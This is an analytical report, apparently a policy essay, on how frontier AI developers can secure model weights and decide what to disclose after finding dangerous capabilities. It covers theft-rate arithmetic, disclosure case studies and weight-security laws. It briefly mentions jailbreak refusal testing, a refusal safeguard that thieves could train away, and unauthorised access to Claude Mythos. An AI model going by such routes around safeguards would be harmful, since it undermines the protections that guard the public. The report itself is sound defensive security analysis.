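Releasing Astra probably made its weights easier to steal, since OpenAI had to put them on more machines to serve customers. Most of the safeguards OpenAI described for the release would not restrict someone who had stolen the weights. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a thief could train those refusals away. OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover two dangers, malicious people using the model and the model acting without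 permission, but did not discuss theft as a third.

The release came 27 days after the first announcement. That is long enough to encrypt checkpoints, cut off accounts and isolate some machines, but far shorter than the six to 12 months that RAND allows for reaching SL3. OpenAI may have already done much of the work. Its posts in August and September didn't give a security level for the weights, so outsiders couldn't tell what kind of thief its security would stop. In December, unnamed sources told the Financial Times that the company was at or just below SL3. If they were right, OpenAI couldn't yet reliably stop states from stealing the weights when it released a model that can break into well-protected systems.

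In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like this. Six months later OpenAI did slow down, and cited its policy as a reason. But the main restrictions on training lasted only weeks, and OpenAI remained among the leading developers. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a developer would pause for a year or more to protect its weights from a state.

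OpenAI may handle the next case under a different policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that the company was already rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were reaching levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the rules in 2023.

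## How a public announcement changes the risk of theft

OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical hacking ability while it was still strengthening the model's security. Anyone who might want to steal the model could read the announcement, as could customers and regulators. A developer that pauses work because its weights are poorly protected has a harder choice about what to disclose, since explaining the pause would reveal that weakness to potential thieves. But a public announcement may also bring help that shortens the time the weights are exposed. Whether the overall risk of theft rises depends on which attackers learn something new and how the developer and others respond.

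### What an announced pause gives away

Suppose a developer announces that it has stopped its staff from using an unreleased model that can help design dangerous viruses. It says staff can use the model again once the weights have SL3 security, probably next summer.

A thief who reads the announcement learns that valuable weights exist. Outsiders can assume that a large developer is always training something, but they don't usually know which attempts succeeded. The thief also learns what the model can do, and so whether it is worth stealing. The condition about SL3 shows that the developer considers its current security inadequate, and the date shows roughly how long the gap may last. A state that needs six months to place someone inside the company could start at once, while a group that needs two years would know not to try.

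Thieves can work out some of the details the developer doesn't announce. Anyone who knows which capability threshold the model crossed can look up the required security standard in the developer's published policy. If the standard is SL3, RAND's estimate of six to 12 months is public too. But thieves won't learn how to break in from the announcement unless the developer says which controls are missing.

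A pause is also more convincing evidence that a model is dangerous than a company's boasts about it. AI companies can profit from talk about how powerful their models are. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15% in November 2026 amid rumours that its technology had broken an encryption method. A spy agency choosing between targets should therefore discount a company's praise of its own model. But a company that gives up revenue or research time by pausing probably believes what it says about the danger.

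Anthropic revealed much less when it announced that it had delayed training its next frontier model, because there were no new weights to steal. The announcement could still encourage an attack on its existing models.

### Attention as a hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* calls part of this problem an attention hazard, which is a risk that comes from drawing attention to an especially powerful idea or fact, even if people already know it. Bostrom reasoned that an adversary has to search countless possible ways to do harm for a good one, so anyone who points to the most promising ones shortens the search.

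A thief who wants a model with a dangerous ability may not know which one to steal. Suppose leading developers hold 50 models or experimental versions between them, one has a dangerous ability, and a thief has the resources to steal only one. Choosing at random gives the thief a 2% chance of picking the dangerous model. An announcement that names it removes the need to guess, even for a thief who already knew about all 50.

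Some evidence suggests that public worry about a weapon can draw a hostile group's interest to it. In 2001, Alan Cullison, a reporter for The Wall Street Journal, bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. It contained a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri discussed chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that the group had become aware of them only because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were easy to make. This is one leader's account, and al-Qaeda never managed a mass attack with such weapons, so it doesn't show that such interest usually leads to an attack.

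### What the developer can gain by speaking

A developer that publicly describes its difficulty securing model weights may hear from security researchers, hardware companies or other developers who have solved part of the problem. Governments can offer things that a company can't buy, such as classified assessments of who is planning an attack. A private briefing would be enough to get much of this help, so only the additional help should count as a benefit of going public.

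Publicity does more to increase the security budget. Before an announcement, the head of security competes for engineers with every product team. Afterwards, directors, investors and large customers will ask how the security work is going, and lawmakers may consider requiring it. Executives will also find it harder to leave a weakness unfixed once they have publicly admitted it.

An announcement also warns the people a thief might attack with the stolen model. If the model is good at breaking into hospital systems, hospitals can install missing updates and disconnect old equipment. These precautions reduce the harm a theft would do and may make the weights less attractive to a thief, though they don't make the weights harder to steal.

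Outsiders can hold a developer to a promise only if they know about it. If a developer tells nobody about a pause, it can resume work before its security is ready, and its board may accept that as a reasonable business decision. If it publishes its condition for resuming, journalists, employees and officials can check whether the condition has been met. Going public also exposes the developer to criticism if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, which should make it more careful about what it claims.

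These benefits are not guaranteed. Public interest may fade within weeks, and extra money won't shorten the time a chip maker needs to design a more secure processor. A vague announcement could attract thieves without giving defenders enough information to act on.

### What outsiders can learn from silence

Saying nothing doesn't always keep a secret. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and they reported this in an American journal. In early 1942, Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

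Flyorov concluded that American physicists had made their research secret, presumably because they were trying to build a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own project. The physicists had indeed been holding back papers since 1940 under a voluntary arrangement, and Flyorov inferred from the missing papers roughly what they would have been too careful to publish. His letter may not have changed much, however, because Soviet spies had already sent home reports on the British project.

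An AI developer can unintentionally reveal that it has discovered a dangerous capability in similar ways. Customers may notice that it has missed an expected release, withdrawn a product without explanation or stopped publishing on one subject. Sudden advertisements for security engineers would be another clue.

An unexplained delay reveals more when the developer usually explains its delays. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has found a dangerous capability. Such a finding would lead to an unexplained delay 80% of the time. Without one, bugs, chip shortages and other ordinary problems would still lead to an unexplained delay 30% of the time. After seeing the delay, the observer should raise the estimate to about 23%. If the developer normally explained its ordinary delays, so that they went unexplained only 5% of the time, the estimate should rise to 64%.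 A developer that wants to keep quiet about dangerous findings would therefore have to be just as quiet about harmless problems, starting long before it finds anything dangerous.

Attempts to hide something can also attract attention. Bostrom warned that an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* describes a small example from November 2026, when an organiser of a cryptography workshop at MIT changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". People online took the change as a sign that Anthropic had broken something important.

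An Anthropic engineer gave another clue by drawing attention to the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members had prepared to examine code-breaking results. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions more clues, including vague social media posts by AI companies' employees and researchers' claims to have seen the findings. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports two weeks of rumours, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, a method that protects much online banking. Elon Musk repeated the claim, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into it.

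The observers correctly believed that Anthropic had a result but were wrong about what it was, so Anthropic's silence revealed less than an announcement would have. But the silence also let a more frightening story spread. A thief who believed that story might have tried to steal a discovery Anthropic didn't have, and would have reached the same servers that held its real models.

### Attempts and success

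An announcement can separately change how often attackers try to steal the weights and how likely each attempt is to succeed. For each group of attackers, multiplying the two gives the expected number of thefts per year. Adding these numbers across groups gives the theft rate r used in earlier examples.

As an invented example, suppose that states make five attempts a year, each with a 4% chance of success, and criminals make ten, each with a 0.1% chance. The rate of successful theft, r, is then 5 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.001, or 0.21 per year. With an exposure window, E, of one year, the chance of theft is 1 − e^(−rE), or 18.9%.

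If publicity raises the number of attempts by states to 5.5 a year and by criminals to 40, the new rate is 5.5 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.001, or 0.26, and the chance of theft over a year rises to 22.9%. The total number of attempts has tripled, but the rate has risen by only about a quarter because most of the new attempts come from criminals, who are very unlikely to succeed. The extra 0.5 attempts a year by states add 0.02 to the rate, while the 30 extra attempts by criminals add 0.03.

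The announcement can still reduce the overall risk if it leads to faster hardening. Halving the window to six months would lower the chance of theft to 12.2%, compared with 18.9% without publicity. The developer would have to shorten the window by 19%, or about ten weeks, to offset the risk added by the announcement.

| Case | Theft rate per year | Exposure window | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
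| No publicity | 0.21 | 12 months | 18.9% |
| Publicity | 0.26 | 12 months | 22.9% |
| Publicity, and help that halves the window | 0.26 | 6 months | 12.2% |
| Publicity that affects attempts for only three months | 0.26, then 0.21 | 12 months | 19.9% |
| Publicity that doubles attempts by states | 0.44 | 12 months | 35.6% |
| The same, and help that halves the window | 0.44 | 6 months | 19.7% |

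The last two rows show how much the risk of theft depends on states. If publicity doubled their attempts to steal the weights, halving the window would not quite offset the increase.

The comparison is also fair only if the announcement causes the faster work. A developer that could have finished in six months without telling anyone would have had a 10.0% chance of theft instead of 12.2%. And halving the window may be unrealistic for SL5, which depends on buildings and chips. Outside help is more likely to shorten a programme that consists mostly of software changes and needs more engineers.

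Extra resources can also make each attempt less likely to succeed. If states' success rate fell from 4% to 3% after publicity, r would drop to 0.205, slightly below its starting value. Careless disclosure about defences can make attempts more likely to succeed, whereas what a developer says about the model mainly affects the number of attempts. If the developer described its missing controls in enough detail to raise states' success rate to 5%, r would be 0.315 and the chance of theft over a year would be 27.0%.

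### Which attackers learn something new

The most capable states probably learn the least from an announcement that a powerful model exists. They have their own AI specialists and can intercept communications, and they may already have a source inside the company. They also follow what developers say. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a journal article. Chen described them as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, though he didn't claim that anyone had used them against China. This shows that his ministry pays attention to leading American models, but not how much it knows about models that companies haven't announced.

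Even a state that already knows about a model may change its plans after an announcement. Public confirmation of a unique and dangerous ability could persuade political leaders to fund a much larger operation. If one of the five state attempts in the example became a top-priority operation with a 30% chance of success, states' contribution to r would rise from 0.20 to 0.46, a far larger increase than dozens of new criminals would cause.

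Smaller states and criminal groups have fewer ways to find out about an unreleased model, so they probably learn more from an announcement. Criminals might see a chance to demand a ransom, even if they had no use for the model themselves. A terrorist group might learn that an AI model could help with a plan it had considered too difficult, though it would probably still need an insider to steal it.

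Employees and contractors who work on the model already know about it, but those in other departments may first learn of it from a public announcement. Recruiters for a hostile group can also use the announcement to work out which employees to approach. For example, if the company names the model and the research team has already listed its members on a public page, recruiters can take names from that page.

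A rival developer may learn from a public announcement, without stealing anything, that a model can do a particular task. It can then put more people on the same problem with less fear of wasting their time. This could spread the dangerous ability sooner, though it would also make the first developer's weights less special.

### Evidence from published software flaws

Software security offers some evidence about how attackers react to publicity. Security specialists have argued for decades over whether people who find a software flaw should publish it at once or wait until the maker has a patch. Several researchers have tried to settle the question by counting attacks.

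The 2006 paper *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, by Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang, compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch and published flaws with one. Its data came from honeypots, which are decoy computers that researchers connect to the internet to attract attackers. On average, flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks. The flaws also differed in other ways, including how long they had been public, so patches may not always be the cause.

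When the three researchers took the passage of time into account, they got a different result. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks at first, but they gradually increased again. Patching a secret flaw caused a sudden rise in attacks, followed by a gradual decline. The rise probably happened because attackers compared the software before and after the patch, used the differences to find the flaw, and attacked machines whose owners hadn't installed the patch yet.

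In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra matched alerts from the intrusion detection systems of 960 clients of an American security company with records of when and how each software flaw was published. Attacks began to spread sooner when a flaw was published immediately than when its finder first gave the software's maker time to respond. Immediate publication also slightly increased the share of companies attacked, but slightly reduced the total number of attacks. Defenders who knew about the flaw may have blocked attacks sooner, leaving attackers with less reason to keep trying.

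A third study, *Before We Knew It* (2012), found a much larger effect. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of the security company Symantec used data from 11 million computers to study flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. The few attackers who knew a secret flaw had used it sparingly, and many others joined in once it became public. All the flaws in this sample had already proved useful to attackers, so the increase may be much smaller for an average flaw.

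The studies give some support to the idea that publicity attracts more attackers and makes them act sooner. They also suggest that the total harm depends on how fast defenders respond. But their percentages can't be applied directly to the theft example, because a published flaw often shows attackers how to break in, while an announcement about a model's abilities shows only that there is something worth stealing. An announcement that describes missing controls is more like a published flaw.

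The same software flaw may also exist on millions of computers, so attackers can use automated tools to try them all, whereas only a few organisations hold a frontier model's weights. Honeypots and intrusion alerts record many crude attacks but may miss a careful operation by a state. Software users can often install a patch within days, but a developer may need months to reach SL3. If attackers respond as quickly to news about a model as to news about a flaw, the developer will be exposed to their increased interest for much longer than software users are.

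Perhaps the most useful finding for a developer is that attackers learned from patches even when nobody had discussed the flaws. A developer that suddenly cuts off its contractors, disconnects a research cluster and cancels access keys will likewise show hundreds of people that something has happened, even if it announces nothing.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

A week in late 2026 shows how partial disclosures can add up. It began on 30 November, when Anthropic published the result behind the rumours. An unreleased version of Claude had found a new way for a future quantum computer to attack two encryption standards meant to resist such computers. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic had first shared the work with outside cryptographers and the US government. The attack was purely theoretical, and three other papers Anthropic released at the same time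 supported the security of the same family of methods.

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had reported further discoveries, which affected some encryption systems in current use. They added that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release the same day, the NSA called the threat significant and urged operators of sensitive government networks to move to stronger encryption immediately.

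The agencies didn't name the companies, explain the discoveries or identify the methods at risk. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, took the warning as a sign that companies might have made breakthroughs they hadn't made public. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an unnamed US official confirmed to The Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, but declined to say who made it.

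The NSA's guidance may have contained hints about the discovery. It told operators to find and remove several widely used methods and suggested longer versions of some established ones as a temporary measure. However, Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA had never approved the listed methods for these networks and did not claim anyone had broken them. A thief reading the guidance could therefore make only a rough guess about the discovery.

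The companies' names soon appeared in the press. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a third-hand account based on a German article about Financial Times reporting, says that the NSA had approached both companies before the rumours began. The agency reportedly wanted them to pause this research, except for work by tightly defined teams in close contact with it. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that there had been a new and valid discovery but that there was no immediate danger. The account doesn't say whether the companies agreed to the request.

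On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that both companies' security was at or just below SL3. According to Gupta's summary of that report, US officials had disclosed that the two companies had developed software that could break some encryption standards. This goes further than the agencies' public statements, which named no company and described no such software. Officials may have said more in private, or outlets may have added to the story as they repeated it.

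By the end of that week, someone who read only the news could know that a valid new discovery existed, which two companies probably had it, that the NSA was worried enough to ask for restrictions on research, and that neither company could reliably keep out state hackers. No single organisation had announced all of this. The agencies withheld the companies' names, but journalists reported them within days, and the security assessments came from other sources. A developer deciding how much to reveal has to expect outsiders to combine its announcement with everything else they can find.

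A thief would probably want the discovered method more than the weights, and a method short enough to email would get past any limit on outgoing data. A thief with enough computing power might also use stolen weights to find the method again. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility of thieves stealing any new code-breaking methods from AI companies. According to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese summary of the Financial Times report, hostile states could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data if they stole the discoveries or made them independently.

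The NSA's warning also helped potential victims, because organisations learned that they should list where they used older encryption and replace it sooner. In June, President Trump had signed an order that gave government agencies until 2030 to partly protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. The warning gave them a reason to act sooner. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the change.

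New encryption can't protect data that an adversary has already copied. The NSA said adversaries were collecting encrypted information to read later. Philip Reiner, who runs the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that this data was now "on an even tighter clock than before". He also wanted AI companies to protect their models as national security assets. Publicity may have made them more likely to do so, but none of these reports shows that either company increased its security spending because of it.

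They also do not describe any attempted theft after the announcements. A few days would be too short to tell whether there had been one, especially since a state might spend months preparing and then keep its success secret. The case therefore shows what thieves could have learned, but it does not show whether they acted on it.

### Unauthorised access after the Mythos announcement

An unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes the group as a handful of members of a private online forum. Anthropic had said it would let only a limited number of companies test the model, because of concern about its ability to find software flaws. The group used the model regularly over the following two weeks, though reportedly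 not for hacking.

The group was probably looking for unreleased AI models regardless of the announcement, since The Next Web reports that its members communicated through a channel dedicated to gathering information about such models. The incident is therefore a less clear example of an announcement attracting intruders than it first appears. The group apparently guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming pattern for earlier models. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

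The group may have learned from the announcement when to look and what name to try. The attempt seems to have succeeded because of the contractor's access and the predictable address. The limited release began at about the same time as the announcement, so we can't tell from the timing which one mattered. If Anthropic had given the model to its chosen partners without telling the public, the contractor might still have heard about it at work.

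Nobody has reported that the group took the weights. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no sign of a breach beyond the contractor's systems. The public knows about the incident because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would have had good reason to keep their access secret.

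Developers could learn more by comparing attempted thefts before and after an announcement, both at the company that made it and at similar companies that didn't. If recorded attempts rose only at the company that made the announcement, publicity would be a likely cause, although the company might also have detected more attempts because it was watching its systems more closely. This comparison would need the records of attempted access that Ro Khanna requested from five developers.

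## Deciding whom to tell, what to say and when

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability late can tell different groups different things at different times. The people who can help usually need only some of the information. A cloud company, for example, has to know which machines to restrict but not what the model can do.

### Whom to tell

| Who learns of the problem | What helpers gain | What thieves learn | Who can hold the developer to account |
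|---|---|---|---|
| Only the staff who must act | Enough to start emergency measures | Nothing, unless somebody talks or the sudden changes attract notice | Nobody outside the team |
| The board | Authority to spend money and stop work | Very little | Directors, who may also want work to continue |
| Government | A chance to warn of attacks, vet staff and test security | Little, unless an agency leaks or a spy reads its files | Officials, if the law gives them powers |
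| Cloud partners | A chance to restrict their own staff and machines | Little, though partners' staff may guess the reason | Partners, through their contracts |
| Rival developers | A chance to test their own models and share repairs | More, since every rival has insiders of its own | Rivals, who profit from any delay |
| The public, told only what the developer has done | Support for a bigger security budget | That something valuable may be badly protected | Journalists, customers and lawmakers, who can't judge whether the response is enough |
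| The public, told about the capability too | Time for likely victims to prepare | Whether the model is worth stealing | The same people, with more to judge by |

Each additional person who knows the secret could leak it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so before the security work ends. The chance of at least one leak is then 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. A developer can probably keep a secret for two weeks, but it shouldn't count on keeping one for nine months. It should write its public statement on the first day in case the news gets out.

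Warning rivals can reduce the overall risk of theft, because they may hold the same dangerous capability without knowing it. In the earlier example of five developers with similar models, each with a theft rate of 0.10 a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one model within a year was 39%. If the first developer halves only its own rate, the chance falls to 36%. If it also warns the other four and they halve theirs, the chance falls to 22%. The leading American developers have already agreed to share information about threats and worrying capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Competition law may make them more cautious about discussing a joint pause.

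### What to say

The most useful public statement tells likely victims how to protect themselves. If the model is good at breaking into hospital systems, the developer can urge hospitals to install updates without naming the model or revealing which security controls are missing and when it expects to finish adding them. If the developer says only that it has paused some work, likely victims have nothing to act on, and outsiders may imagine something worse, as they did during the encryption rumours.

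A developer that publishes its security status on a fixed schedule reveals less when something goes wrong, because readers who expect an update every three months won't take one as a sign of trouble.

### When to speak

The developer could disclose the discovery on the first day or wait about two weeks until emergency measures are in place. If the theft rate is 0.10 a year until then and publicity raises it by a quarter, disclosing on the first day adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of theft, which hardly justifies waiting.

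A better reason to wait is that an announcement could prompt thieves to act sooner. An employee who has been considering theft, or an intruder already inside the network, would learn that their access was about to end. If this raised the rate of theft tenfold for two weeks, the chance of a theft in that time would be 3.8% instead of 0.4%. Outsiders can't do much to help in two weeks, so the developer loses little by waiting.

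This doesn't justify waiting nine months for SL3 before telling anyone. Well before then, the developer will have cut off most of the people who might have rushed to steal the weights, and outside help could have shortened the work. The developer also shouldn't wait if it finds signs that someone has already taken the weights. The thief already knows about the theft, so staying silent mainly keeps the people it could harm from preparing.

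### What software disclosure can teach

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days. The finder then publishes the details, in many cases even if the repair isn't ready, so the maker has a reason to hurry.

The practice suits flaws that a model finds in other people's software, because the makers can patch them. It is poorly suited to the model's own weights, because potential victims can't patch the weights and better security at the developer doesn't help once a copy has been stolen. The developer also both finds and fixes the weaknesses in its own security, so no outsider sets the deadline. And 90 days is much shorter than the six to 12 months that RAND allows for reaching SL3, so publishing the details on time would reveal weaknesses that still existed.

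Private notice is also hard to keep secret when many companies need it. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel about processor flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but published on 3 January after outsiders noticed odd changes to the public code of the Linux operating system and began to work out the reason for them. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before telling the US government.

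A developer could still set a deadline by giving an agency or an auditor a sealed account of what it found, with a date for finishing the security work. The recipient could publish a summary if the developer missed that date without good reason. The developer could also add random text to the account and publish the account's hash. The random text would prevent outsiders from testing guesses about the contents against the hash. If the developer later released the account, they could use the hash to check that it hadn't been changed. The developer would have to publish a hash every month, even with nothing to report, because publishing one only after a discovery would reveal that there had been one.

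### What government can add

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe several ways the US government could help developers. One is to share threat intelligence, such as a warning that a particular group is trying to recruit staff. Experts they interviewed complained that the government's information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that there were too many agencies to deal with. Mitch and colleagues suggest making one agency the main contact, giving some company staff security clearances, and declassifying short extracts that pass on a warning without exposing its source. They also caution that a security team can receive more information than it can use.

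The government could also help vet employees, as it already does for transport workers. This would help over a nine-month programme but not in the first weeks. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could test a developer's security by attacking its systems as a thief would. The police can legally do things that a company can't, such as searching a suspect's home or seizing a server. But investigators may want to watch an intruder to gather evidence, even though the developer wants the intruder out at once.

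Brianna Rosen wants the government to give OpenAI and Anthropic specialised security expertise and classified threat assessments. She told the Financial Times that stronger protection would also mean isolating systems, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access, Gupta reports. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, wants requirements that would make the companies invest more themselves.

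The two proposals work better together, because a company can decline help it finds inconvenient. Mitch and colleagues expect voluntary cooperation to produce the least security of the four approaches they compare. They think government-enforced standards would produce the most, at the highest cost to industry.

### What telling the government may cost

The developer may lose control over what happens next. According to one account of the encryption case, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause most of their research on code-breaking. The government can also forbid publication in some situations. In 1978, after George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on a cipher device, the government ordered him not to discuss the invention. It withdrew the order after protests.

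Officials may also insist on security clearances, which could exclude foreign researchers whom the developer needs for the security work. An agency that hacks other countries might prefer to keep a newly found flaw secret for its own use, which would leave the public exposed.

Governments have trouble keeping secrets too. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people, mostly from background checks. A developer should therefore give an agency only what it needs to help, and keep the full list of missing controls on its own premises, where officials can read it.

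These drawbacks are reasons to agree on terms before an emergency. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, but a developer that has never worked with an agency may spend the first week working out whom to contact.

### What the law requires

Two American states and the European Union have rules on how developers protect weights and what they disclose. This table compares the main duties of the largest developers.

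| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act |
| Security of weights | Publish and follow its own practices for unreleased weights | The same, described in detail | Set a security goal and show the AI Office how it meets it |
| When it must report a theft | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | The same | If the theft counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
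| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe the incident occurred | Five days |
| What it must publish | A safety framework, and risk summaries with each new model | The same | High-level summaries when they are needed to reduce risk |
| What it may redact | Details that would harm trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | In reports on its models to the AI Office, only what national security law requires |

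Neither California nor New York sets a minimum level of security. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published practices, but it can choose modest ones. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

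In both states, a theft of model weights also doesn't count as a reportable incident until someone is hurt. If a thief copied the weights in March and first hurt someone with them in August, the theft would not become reportable until August. A developer has only 24 hours to alert an authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that deadline doesn't apply to a theft that has hurt nobody. New York's original version was stricter and listed unauthorised access to a model's weights among the incidents a developer must report, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains the injury condition, and the governor signed it in March 2026.

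The five-day European deadline for reporting a serious breach, described in BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, applies even if no one is injured. A theft of frontier weights would almost certainly qualify as a serious breach.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also gives officials far more detail about security than either state receives. (GPAI means general-purpose AI.) A developer that signs the code must send the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, a report describing its protections and how far they match guidance such as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report must include any available outside security reviews. If the developer learns that a model on the European market is materially more capable than it had assumed, it must update the report and give the AI Office the new version within five business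 days of confirming it.

However, these reports are due only when a model goes on the market. If a developer finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model and stops its staff from using it, none of the three sets of rules clearly requires the developer to tell the public. In California, the developer's regular summary to the state would have to cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally, but those summaries are confidential.

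The developer can stay silent, but California and New York forbid it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Blaming a delay on a chip shortage when the real reason is weak security could therefore be illegal. If the emergency measures materially change the developer's safety framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

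### Anthropic's redacted roadmap

Anthropic publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap with some parts removed, partly to protect its intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full version.

Outsiders can still check some things in the public version, which gives target dates, keeps an archive of old goals and explains each change. For example, they can see that Anthropic moved one deadline from May to September and why. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will push its departments to work together. It also says it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it failed to achieve them.

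Thieves can also use the published targets. From Anthropic's target of July 2027 for general hardening, they can infer roughly how long some weaknesses may last, and from its new goals for the physical security of data centres, they can infer another place to look. Anthropic apparently thinks the pressure to finish on time is worth this risk. That seems reasonable for a goal as broad as general hardening, but publishing a date for fixing one particular weakness would be riskier.

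The redactions also protect less against states than against criminals, because anyone who recruits one full-time employee can probably read the redacted parts. Meanwhile, outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's claim that it has achieved a "strong majority" of the planned improvements.

### Whether secrecy hides poor security

Secrecy also lets a company with bad security hide the problem from customers and lawmakers, though a capable thief can still find it by probing. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a developer should be able to describe its permanent defences in some detail. It has a much better case for hiding a specific weakness it is still repairing.

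An outside auditor could read the sensitive records on the developer's premises and publish only whether the company meets SL3. But if well-protected companies publish their results, readers will guess that a company that publishes nothing has failed. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing every company's result several months late, after the companies have had time to fix problems.

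Auditors also need detailed standards to assess developers against. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's framework with existing standards and found no detailed standard for several of them, including limits on outgoing data and monitoring of how people and programs use the weights. An auditor may also hesitate to fail a developer that pays it. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

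Lawmakers in California and New York considered compulsory audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, which would have given a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*. The final law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final New York law dropped audits and whistleblower protections.

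Confidential reporting by employees can reveal a problem that an auditor misses. California protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they have reasonable cause to tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, so badly protected weights could qualify. These rules may not cover a technician who notices an unlocked server room, though the state's general whistleblower law may help. Large developers must also let covered staff report anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation.

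Confidential reports are useful only if the officials who receive them can recognise weak security and have the power to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the EU code, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They urged the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and hire technical experts faster and pay them more than governments usually do. They warned that otherwise many of the few experts who want to work in government would go to places like Britain's AI Security Institute.
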